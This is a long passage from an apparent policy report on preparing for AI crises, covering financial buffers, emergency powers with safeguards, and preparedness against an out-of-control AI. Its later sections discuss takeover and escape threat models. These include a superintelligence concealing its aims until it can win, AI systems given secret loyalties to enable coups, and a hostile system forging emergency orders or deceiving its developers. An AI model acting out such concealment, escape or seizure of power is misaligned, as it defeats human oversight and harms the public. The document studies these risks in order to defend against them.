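Slow diffusion of AI also creates a financial risk. The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science, and much of that money will be wasted if customers adopt AI slowly.

Wachter and Wachter calculate that if the companies' spending is sensible, they must expect the economy to grow by about 7% a year in the long run, though with large risks. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. If the gain were close to his estimate, many data centres would not earn back their cost.

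How much a bust hurts the wider economy depends on who financed the boom. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value after the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, yet American unemployment peaked at only 6.3%, partly because shareholders bore most of the losses. In the 2008 financial crisis the losses fell on banks and indebted households, and unemployment reached 10%. Technology companies paid for the first years of the AI boom mostly from their own profits, but they are borrowing more. In 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion of financing, most of it debt, for a single data centre project in Louisiana.

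A bank might have $100 of loans, $10 of them to data centres, and $10 of capital. If half of the data centre loans fail and the bank recovers 40 cents on each failed dollar because old AI chips sell for so little, it loses $3 and survives. If it had lent $40 to data centres, the same failure rate would cost it $12, which is more than its capital, and bankrupt it. Regulators should therefore find out now how much each bank has lent to AI projects, including through investment funds that borrow from banks and lend the money on.

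Bank capital, unemployment insurance and household cash suit a bust well because it resembles the recessions they were designed for. Shares do not suit it well, since a software engineer who keeps her savings in technology shares could lose them in the same month as her job. Even an S&P 500 index fund had about a third of its money in seven technology companies in 2025. Governments can be just as exposed. California's income tax revenue from share sales and stock options fell by about two-thirds within two years of the dot-com peak.

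### Saving before a rapid takeoff

People who expect a rapid takeoff have reasons both to save less and to save more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why they might save less. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to go without today, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone has even less. Either way, people lend less and want to borrow more, so interest rates rise. The simplest version of the argument is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

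real interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ willingness to shift spending over time

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. If impatience is 1% a year and willingness to shift consumption over time is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues assume that well-behaved transformative AI would raise world growth to at least 30% a year, which would raise the real rate to at least 31%. A yearly risk of extinction raises the real rate in the same way as extra impatience.

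In a test using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from up to 89 countries, real interest rates were on average about half a percentage point higher for each extra percentage point of growth that forecasters expected. The link was statistically clear, but growth forecasts explained only a small part of the movement in rates.

If the theory is right, bond prices can show when investors expect transformative AI. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in an online post, they concluded from low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either such AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

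Real rates have risen since then, but AI does not seem to be the main reason. In July 2026, yields on long-term inflation-protected American bonds were much higher than had been usual for decades, according to Axios' *What the rise in "real yields" says about markets* (2026). Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimate that the natural rate, the real rate the economy settles at once temporary shocks pass, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They found that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around major AI releases. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and most of it remains unexplained. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields also jumped after new American tariffs and the start of the Iran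 war.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 AI releases and also found that yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts a rise. Investors may have decided that AI would slow growth in ordinary people's spending, or that an extreme outcome had become less likely. They may also expect the gains to go to rich people who save most of their income, which would push rates down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favours another explanation, that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

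Low interest rates are weak evidence that transformative AI is far away, because uncertainty alone could keep them low. People save more when they might end up poorer. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the prospect of 7% growth raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues concede that if AI creates goods nobody can buy today, people might still want to save for them however rich they become.

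People might also save to compete with each other. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that save more because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. Interest rates rise, but nobody gains a larger share because everyone saves more. The model predicts implausibly high saving, though it shows why advice to save more cannot protect everyone's relative position.

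A large rise in interest rates would reduce the value of some buffers. If the real yield on a bond that pays out once, in 30 years, goes from 2% to 5%, the bond loses 58% of its value. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rising rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Governments that already have 30-year fixed-rate debt would gain, but those that still needed to borrow would pay much more.

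### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

Workers who expect AI to replace them have a reason to save more, and shares in AI companies seem the obvious investment. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a small yearly chance of a sudden leap in AI productivity. The leap raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so that household consumes a quarter less than before. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while those from other companies rise by 20%.

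Investors bid up the price of AI shares because these shares pay most when households are poorest. If the yearly chance of a leap is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. If the leap also has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the multiple for AI shares falls to 20.5, because no one would be alive to collect the dividends.

The high price of AI shares removes much of the protection they offer. At 26.5 times the dividend, $100 of AI shares pays about $3.80 a year before the leap and $12.10 after it. The same $100 in other shares pays $7.50 and then $9.00. A household that buys AI shares instead of others receives about a third more if the leap happens, but about half as much every year until it does. To replace $10,000 a year of lost wages with the rise in dividends, it would need about $120,000 of AI shares, which few of the people most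 at risk could afford.

An AI system wrote nearly all of the paper. Chen says in the preface that one result, about when households would choose to block AI development, is wrong as stated. The share prices do not depend on that result, but they depend on the assumption that publicly traded AI companies will profit from the leap. Chow and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that assumption. The winner might be a privately held company, a promise to cap or donate profits might leave shareholders with little, and a government might seize the technology.

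Higher interest rates also reduce what future profits are worth today. With Chow and colleagues' benchmark numbers, the interest rate is always one percentage point higher than economic growth, so a share whose dividends grow as fast as the economy costs 100 times its annual dividend whether growth is 1% or 30%. News of a takeoff would not change the share's price, but its owner would earn 31% a year afterwards. Broad share ownership could therefore be valuable even if nobody made a quick profit from the news.

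### Taxing AI when wages shrink

Most people own few shares, so how well they do in a rapid takeoff would depend heavily on what governments can tax. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, finds that taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue while AI is replacing workers but people still buy most of what the economy produces. Such a tax reaches the owners of AI companies when they spend their profits. It also works for a country with no AI companies of its own, because it applies where the customers live. The main drawback is that it raises prices for people who have just lost their wages, so the state would have to give some of the money back to them.

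Later, AI systems might use a growing share of output for power stations, chips and more AI. Human spending would then be too small a tax base, and the state would have to tax the AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing them to harvesting a resource that grows, such as a forest. Suppose the stock of AI capital would grow by 20% a year without tax. A yearly tax of 15% of the stock raises three times as much at first as a tax of 5%, but the stock then grows by only 5% a year, compared with 15% under the lower tax. After about 12 years, the lower tax raises more each year. The best rate therefore depends on how long people can wait for the revenue, and those who have just lost their income cannot wait long.

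In Chen's model, taxes could also work well after a very large leap. In an extreme version, the economy grows tenfold while the typical household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the AI owners would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted.

These results assume that a government can pass the tax and that the owners cannot move their profits away or block the law. A parliament could prepare by agreeing now on tax changes that take effect automatically if wages fall below, say, half of GDP. Companies with little to lose today would have less reason to fight such a law now than after the takeoff.

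### When financial claims stop working

A share or a bank balance is a claim on goods that other people will supply later, and it can lose its value if property rights change, even while production continues. In 1918 the new Soviet government cancelled Russia's debts, and more than a million French savers lost money. A state that nationalised its AI companies could make their shares worthless in the scenario people had bought them for, though citizens might still gain if the state shared the profits. A small group that seized power with AI's help would have no need to honour anyone's shares.

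Money also fails when people cannot buy what they need at any price. In wartime Britain, shoppers needed ration coupons as well as cash. If factories and payment networks stop, bank savings cannot replace stored food and fuel.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to pay or collect. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show in *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of their study, that extinction and unlimited abundance affect asset prices identically, because savings are useless in both. Financial planning can therefore help only in the futures between those extremes, so a saver can ignore the extremes when choosing what to own.

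### Financial buffers in each scenario

| Buffer | Slow diffusion | Rapid takeoff | Misalignment scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash savings | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Broad shares | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Irrelevant |
| AI shares | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps its value | Irrelevant |
| Land | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
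| Public ownership, including sovereign wealth funds | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Unemployment insurance | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned | Irrelevant |
| Private insurance | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps it if redesigned | Irrelevant |
| Bank capital | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Irrelevant |
| Government borrowing room | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps it if redesigned |

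If AI spreads slowly, the most likely large financial shock from it is a market bust. Cash is a household's best protection against that because it does not fall with the market. AI shares are safe only as a small part of a mixed portfolio. Insurers need limits on how many of their customers can depend on the same software, and the state could perhaps cover losses above a set amount.

In a rapid takeoff, cash helps people through the first months but then falls far behind a growing economy, so longer-term savings should be in a diversified range of shares. Unemployment insurance would need funding from taxes other than those on wages, coverage for people who never found a first job, and a way to pay millions of new claimants quickly. Banks would need their capital to cover losses on loans that used to look safe, such as mortgages to lawyers and accountants. Governments could prepare by reducing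 deficits and borrowing long-term at fixed rates before interest rates rise.

Land might become very valuable if AI can replace workers but cannot make more land. Its price could still fall if interest rates rise, because higher rates reduce the present value of future rents. A plot that earns $1,000 a year is worth $50,000 at a real rate of 2% and $10,000 at 10%, so the rent would have to rise fivefold to keep the price at $50,000.

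Of these assets, only public ownership reaches people who have no savings. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. But the governor halved the payment in 2016 when oil income fell, so a similar fund for AI would need stronger legal protection.

In a sudden misalignment crisis, banknotes might work for a few days or weeks after electronic payments fail, so households could keep some at home. Banks would first need offline copies of their customers' balances, because capital would not help if they could no longer tell who owned what. A government that regained control would need to borrow heavily to rebuild, as governments do after wars, so governments should also keep offline records of their debts and a plan for selling bonds without the usual computer systems.

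Under gradual disempowerment, shares might keep rising in value while shareholders lost their influence over the companies. Land that people can live on and farm would be worth more to them than an investment that tracks land prices, as long as courts still protected their title. Public ownership would help if citizens could still decide how to use the profits, and the best time to secure that right is while the state still depends on their work and taxes.

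## Do prepared institutions and emergency powers help or do harm?

Grain, fuel and money help in a crisis only if somebody has the right to release them and knows how. An institutional buffer, which provides both, consists of a named lead body, legal authority, trained staff, tested plans and working contacts, all in place before the crisis.

Suppose engineers discover on a Sunday night that an uncontrolled AI agent is running in a commercial data centre. If no body has been chosen to lead the response, three ministries may each assume that another is dealing with it. They can only ask the company to switch off its machines unless they have legal authority to order it. They also need the phone number of a manager they can reach at that hour, and staff who can understand the agent's activity records.

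Prepared institutions take a long time to build because each step depends on the one before. If parliament takes 18 months to create an agency, and the agency then takes a year to recruit staff and six months to train them, it will be ready after three years.

### Britain's preparations

In 2026 Britain's government and Parliament both examined the country's preparations and reached very different conclusions.

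In Britain, the department responsible for a subject usually leads the response to emergencies in that area. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, takes over in the largest crises. It has written a plan for each catastrophic risk, with rough thresholds for taking charge and a list of the data it would need, according to the UK Government's update on its response to the Covid-19 inquiry.

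*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a progress report from July, describes a National Capabilities Assessment that checked 23 response capabilities against official worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the results. The Cabinet Office says it is now dealing with the weaknesses, but the assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot judge which capabilities are weak. A capability could also pass without being tested against an AI crisis, because the government still lists AI among its longer-term challenges.

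The UK government has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023 and held its largest ever pandemic exercise. Its approach to planning also suits AI crises well. As *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* explains, the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, whatever the cause.

In November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* called the government complacent and the country underprepared. It found dozens of committees, strategies and plans with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected. The plans mostly deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, rather than several that trigger one another. The committee was shocked to learn that Britain imports 80% of the active ingredient for penicillin from China and closed its last antibiotics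 factory in 2025.

The report recommends a cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, an annual statement by the prime minister, and compulsory stress tests for companies and public services. The National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), published with it, also calls for regular tests of backup communications.

The security minister, Angela Eagle, had already argued against a separate resilience minister in evidence to the National Resilience Committee (2026) in July. She said the people who run a sector every day know most about its risks, and a separate emergency body would have to handle everything without specialist knowledge. Roger Hargreaves, the official who runs the system, added that other organisations would pass their responsibilities to any new local body.

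These arguments are strong for floods and fuel shortages but weaker for AI, because officials may not know at first what kind of emergency they face. If an AI agent disrupted power, telephones and hospitals on the same morning, no single department would clearly be responsible. Britain therefore needs a body that takes charge by default until the cause is known, and this probably matters more than whether its minister has other duties.

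Britain's experience also gives reason to discount official confidence. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, a peer recalled Hargreaves telling an earlier committee that other governments regarded Britain's risk assessment as a gold standard. Officials also told that committee that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people, but about 211,000 had died by the time of the debate.

Contacts outside London can correct mistakes like this. Eagle told the committee that during the pandemic central government expected 8,000 or 9,000 people in her area, the Wirral, to need shielding from infection. The real number was three or four times higher, and local organisations found out because they knew where people lived. The government is now giving a total of £2.5 million to five local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and councils, to try out stronger arrangements.

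Britain's AI preparations are newer. On 20 July the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appointed the first cabinet-level AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and broke up the science department, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). A new taskforce that reports to the prime minister took over responsibility for the AI Security Institute. This brings AI expertise closer to the prime minister, who would have to act in a crisis, but reorganisations also break some of the working contacts that a buffer depends on.

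In a statement to Parliament in October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents. He said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks. The AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical specialists, gives Britain a strong start, but the new capability will also need authority and rehearsals. Outside experts still see work to do, including the Institute for Government, which published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026) in December.

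Britain's largest weakness may be that it does not control its access to the most capable AI systems. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Britain does not know whether, or on what terms, it will be able to use those systems. A response team that relies on a foreign model to analyse an incident could lose access to the model while the incident is under way.

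### Building the capacity to regulate before regulating

Governments that regulate AI too early may write bad rules, and those that wait may lack staff, information or powers when they need them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build regulatory capacity now and decide later whether to use it.

Their case rests on five assumptions. The first three are that transformative AI may well arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it. The other two are that it will eventually need some governance because of its military uses, and that good institutions take so long to build that waiting for certainty may leave too little time.

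They recommend requiring companies to report on their most advanced systems, protecting employees who reveal dangers, and testing models before release. They also want legal definitions that officials can update without a new act of parliament, better security for AI models, and secure ways for allied governments to share what they learn. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers money but place a negligible burden on AI companies.

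*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, reaches similar conclusions. It recommends that the US government detect new risks, change policy quickly and contain incidents, with an existing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the lead. It warns supporters of light regulation that one disaster could turn the public against AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power.

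People who trust markets to make AI safe can object that an agency with staff and flexible powers will look for reasons to use those powers. Supporters of strict precaution worry that governments will keep building capacity rather than using it while companies release dangerous systems. The ability to intervene has no value if nobody is willing to use it, and using it may become harder as AI companies grow richer and more influential.

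Winter and Bullock also claim that nearly anything that even slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth its cost. This standard is too generous because almost every proposal would meet it, so a government couldn't use it to choose between them.

The disagreement can depend on how likely governments are to misuse their powers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose building regulatory capacity costs 1 unit, and there is a 20% chance of a crisis in which having it prevents 30 units of harm. The expected benefit is 6 units, for a net gain of 5. Now add a 10% chance that a government misuses the powers and causes 40 units of harm. The expected loss from misuse is 4 units, which reduces the net gain to 1. If the chance of misuse is 15%, that expected loss rises to 6 units, and building the capacity produces a net loss of 1.

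Governments can freely build capacity that is hard to turn against the public, such as expert staff and whistleblower protections. They should attach limits from the start to any power that officials can redefine for themselves, because such powers are much easier to abuse.

### Why resilience matters more as incidents grow worse

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could help a country win a race with other countries, though its government might see preparedness measures as slowing it down. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in complex ways and there is little time to correct mistakes. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to systems that are already like this, so Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become normal.

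If so, countries should care about the total benefits of AI minus the harm from its accidents over many years. Suppose one country adopts AI immediately, gains 10 units a year and loses 4 to accidents. Another starts two years later and gains the same 10 but loses only 2 because it prepared better. The first country is 12 units ahead when the second starts, but the second nets 2 more each year and catches up six years after it starts.

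Jackson finds that resilience matters more as incidents become more severe, affect more of the system and spread more easily. In a mild future it protects profits, but in a harsh one it may determine whether a state can function. Preparation already lags behind AI adoption. In a 2026 Deloitte survey he cites, only about one in five companies using AI had mature governance for autonomous agents.

The argument is strongest for slow diffusion, where the race lasts long enough for the better-prepared country to catch up. In a rapid takeoff, a two-year lead might become permanent. Jackson also assumes large benefits in all his scenarios and does not address who receives them, so a country could win the race he describes even if most of its citizens end up worse off.

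### How fast can institutions react?

Two episodes from 2026 show how much reaction times can differ. On 12 June, three days after the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on 1 July.

The Commerce Department could act so fast because it already had the power under export control laws, which Congress had passed mainly to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. But an executive order that same month had called for a voluntary system of government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration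 was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The episode supports both sides of the argument about regulatory capacity. A government with existing powers can stop a product within days, but companies and the public may not know what would make it do so again. A purpose-built law could have allowed officials to act just as fast and also specified what evidence they needed, who could appeal and when the order would end.

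OpenAI can act much faster on its own machines. It paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

| Action | Measured from | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops a job's model output | The halt order | Up to 35 seconds |
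| Britain passes the Coronavirus Act 2020 | Its introduction in Parliament | 6 days |
| Anthropic restores its two withdrawn models | The withdrawal | 19 days |
| Britain passes its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The start of work on it | More than five years |

The last figure comes from Martin (2026), *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. Parliament was still debating the bill in November.

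The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If staff take six hours to notice a problem and another hour to agree that it is serious, the model will have had seven hours to act, and halving the 35 seconds would make no practical difference. Better monitoring, or letting a night-shift engineer halt a job without calling a director, would save far more time. The system also covers only OpenAI's own jobs, so it could not stop a copy of the model running elsewhere.

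### What can be decided in advance

In a March 2026 study of past crises, the London policy institute Chatham House found that leaders seldom create new forms of governance and more often put existing arrangements into action quickly. In 2016, governments agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigerators, partly because an American-led draft had been ready for years. Britain's Coronavirus Act passed in six days, partly because officials had drafted a bill for pandemic influenza after an earlier exercise.

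Governments often set up good lines of communication too late. Washington and Moscow created their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, though it would have been most useful during the crisis. Governments could avoid repeating this delay by agreeing now on emergency channels for AI, including with rivals, as CNAS also recommends.

Many other steps don't require knowing what the crisis will be:

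- **The order.** Lawyers can draft a halt order that leaves blanks for the company, the model, the reasons and the number of hours.
- **The people.** The lead body can keep a list of duty officers at AI companies, data centres and power companies, and call them at random hours to check that they answer.
- **The technical judgement.** Parliament can name the institute whose assessment ministers must obtain before they act, or immediately afterwards if there is no time.
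- **The foreign partners.** Allied institutes can agree to share evidence and send specialists to each other, as countries already do for disease outbreaks.

Contacting businesses may be easier than it looks. Nine retailers sell about 94.5% of the food in British supermarkets, according to the National Resilience Committee. That concentration is dangerous if one of them fails, but it also means a minister could reach almost the whole sector by calling nine companies.

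Chatham House also wants emergency powers that switch on automatically under defined conditions. This could save hours, but it could cause many false alarms. Suppose a monitoring system examines 10,000 suspicious events a year, of which five are real emergencies. If it catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only one in 21 of its roughly 105 alarms is genuine. An opponent could also trigger the powers on purpose. An automatic trigger should therefore summon people and preserve evidence, and those people should decide whether to use the powers.

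Nobody can settle in advance whether the evidence in a particular case is convincing, or whether stopping a system would do more harm than leaving it on. Exercises can at least show officials how difficult these judgements are before they have to make one.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, which usually let a government temporarily act by decree, move money or restrict rights. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether these provisions save lives. They compared how much power constitutions give the executive in an emergency with what happened after natural disasters in many countries.

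Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, even after allowing for how severe the disaster was. They had not expected this, and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Basic rights also suffered more where governments could declare an emergency more easily.

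The study can't prove that emergency powers caused the deaths, because countries with weak relief services may also have written stronger powers into their constitutions. An earthquake is also a poor model for an AI crisis, in which a few hours' delay might matter more. Still, the result undermines the common assumption that stronger emergency powers lead to a better response.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Here too, causation may run partly the other way, since a democracy already in trouble is more likely to declare an emergency.

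Even stable democracies find emergency powers hard to give up. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept renewing it for more than 45 years. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. The government ended it after two years, having first moved versions of several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

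An AI emergency could be even harder to end, because engineers may never be able to prove that every copy of an escaped system has been deleted. A government that wanted to keep its emergency powers could always claim, perhaps correctly, that the danger remained.

### Coups that need fewer people

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. About two and a half hours later, 190 members, some of whom had climbed the fence to get in, voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, attributed this to citizens' resistance and the half-hearted way soldiers and police had carried out their orders.

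The people needed to carry out past emergency powers acted as a check on them. A decree has no effect unless clerks process it, police enforce it and soldiers are willing to use force. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn the press.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, identifies three main ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone inside an AI company could give systems a secret loyalty that persists after governments and armies adopt them. Or a small group could have sole access to systems that are far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

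Human refusal could quickly become a weaker check on coups if AI systems replace commanders. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each of whom has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If AI systems that always obey replace 17 of them, the chance that the other three all obey is 0.8³, or about 51%.

Real commanders watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, so the first figure is too low. The direction of the change is still right, and it requires AI to be only more obedient than people, not more brutal. It doesn't require misalignment either, because AI that does exactly what its operators want makes this danger worse. A rapid takeoff with perfectly aligned systems could therefore be the riskiest time to give a government emergency powers.

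Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that several independent groups check them for secret loyalties, and that armies buy from more than one supplier. They also want rules that stop any single person from directing enough military AI to seize power. If these rules held, AI could be a better check on coups than people are, because a machine has no career to protect and cannot be threatened.

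Building AI systems to refuse unlawful orders raises its own problems. An emergency decree may change the law, so a system built to obey the law needs a test for whether a decree is lawful, and whoever writes that test has great power. A planner worried about misalignment will also hesitate to build armed machines that can disobey orders. It is safer to keep people in enough essential posts that a leader still needs their consent.

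### Safeguards and what they cost in speed

Safeguards on emergency powers have a reputation for causing delay, but most of them need not delay the first response at all.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Powers that continue because nobody acts | None at first; renewal takes time during the crisis |
| Legislative review | A leader who extends the emergency alone | None if the vote comes afterwards; hours or days if it comes first |
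| Judicial review | Orders that exceed the law | None if it comes afterwards; perhaps an hour for a duty judge |
| Divided authority | One person, or one forged order, using the powers | Minutes, or much longer if someone is unreachable |
| Limits on automated enforcement | Mass action against people without human consent | Large, and partly deliberate |

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act combines several of these safeguards. Ministers can make emergency regulations immediately, but the regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Courts can also review them. Ministers didn't use the act even for COVID-19, when they relied on other laws, so its safeguards remain largely untested. The government has started asking for views on a review of the act, and that review would be a good opportunity to say how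 the act applies to AI.

Expiry dates on emergency powers work badly when renewal becomes a habit, as it did with the national emergency the US declared in 1979. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed making each renewal harder. A simple majority of the legislature could approve the first two or three months, but later extensions would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%. This would not slow the initial response, but a minority could later end powers the country still needed, which is a serious risk if an escaped AI system is still active.

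Legislators and judges also need independent advice. If the only people who understand the evidence work for the government or the AI company, a vote or a court hearing may add delay without providing a real check. A small technical staff for parliament would help, and so would a few judges with security clearance and some training in AI.

Divided authority requires two people from separate institutions to agree. If each is reachable within ten minutes 95% of the time, both are reachable only about 90% of the time. If each has two deputies, the chance of reaching someone from each institution rises to more than 99.9%, provided that absences are unrelated.

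Limits on automated enforcement slow the state the most. If an official must review every case, and 200 officials can each review 30 a day, the state can act against at most 6,000 people a day, however many its software identifies. This protects people, because mass repression then needs many officials to cooperate. Governments should let software disconnect machines, because computer networks, like power grids, need automatic defences. But they should require a named official to approve every fine, arrest or bank account freeze.

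A law for AI emergencies could combine these ideas. A duty officer could halt a named model for 24 hours. A minister and the head of an independent institute could together extend the halt to seven days, and anything longer would need the approval of parliament or a court. The first halt would be as quick as under a dictatorship, and it would expire if nobody could justify it.

### Institutions and emergency powers in each scenario

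| Measure | Slow diffusion | Rapid takeoff | Misalignment scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert bodies and trained staff | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Plans, contacts and exercises | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Powers to obtain information from AI companies | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned |
| Powers to halt particular AI systems | Keeps its value | Keeps it if redesigned | Keeps it if redesigned |
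| Broad emergency powers over people | Keeps it if redesigned | Harmful | Keeps it if redesigned |

If AI spreads slowly, institutions have time to learn from each incident, and Jackson's argument applies most directly. Governments can build expertise, test it on ordinary emergencies and correct their laws. Broad emergency powers still need better limits, because past misuse of them was unrelated to AI.

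In a rapid takeoff, an expert body would need to update its plans every few months, and officials would need advance permission to halt an AI system briefly. Broad powers over people become harmful because obedient AI removes the human check on those powers. Governments may still need to ration goods or requisition fuel, and could do so under narrow laws.

In a sudden misalignment crisis, someone has to coordinate the response, and both the exercises and the capability ratings described earlier showed a great need for coordination. Expert bodies would need tools that don't depend on the suspect AI, and they could rely on information from companies only if the companies had not been deceived by their own systems. Rationing or evacuation might require broad powers, but a hostile system could forge orders under those powers, so divided authority matters even more than in other emergencies.

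Under gradual disempowerment, emergency powers are irrelevant because nobody declares an emergency. A standing institution could still help by collecting agencies' yearly reports on what their staff can run without AI and asking the armed forces for the same.

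## If an AI system is out of control, can ordinary preparedness change the outcome?

Stores, continuity plans and backups help people hold out until somebody solves the underlying problem. Some researchers think nobody could solve the problem of an out-of-control AI. *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that a superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win as easily as a modern chess program beats the best human player. If that is right, a grain reserve would make almost no difference to the outcome. In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, an American research centre, a researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* said that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

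### The case that preparation is futile

People store food, masks and build bunkers to protect themselves from dangers they can imagine. A system far more capable than they are could look for a danger they had missed, and it would need to find only one. It would have no reason to act openly until it expected to win, so there might be no warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. On this view, governments should stop anyone from building it, because nothing they do afterwards will help.

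The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The first premise is the important one for preparedness. Whether an AI could destroy humanity depends on its capability, speed and physical reach.

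The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the program Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight, though newer programs have since beaten grandmasters with the same handicap. A head start, such as control of the power stations, can make up for lesser ability, but a wider gap in ability requires a bigger head start.

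Preparation is useless if an AI system becomes unbeatable within hours of anyone noticing that it is dangerous, but if that takes two years and the system fails several times along the way, people can learn from each attempt. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves several questions open, including what happens before the first superhuman system.

Physical reach may be the weakest assumption for now. AI systems need electricity, chips and repairs, and people provide all of them. Even in the book's account, a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, according to The Spectator. While it does, people can cut off its power if they can live without power themselves. Robots that could run power stations and chip factories would remove this protection.

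Preparation is futile if all three assumptions hold, but a planner who thinks there is a 90% chance that they do should still give it some value. If people could survive one crisis in ten, and a reserve would prevent 60 units of harm in that one, the reserve prevents 6 units per crisis on average, and it also helps in storms.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

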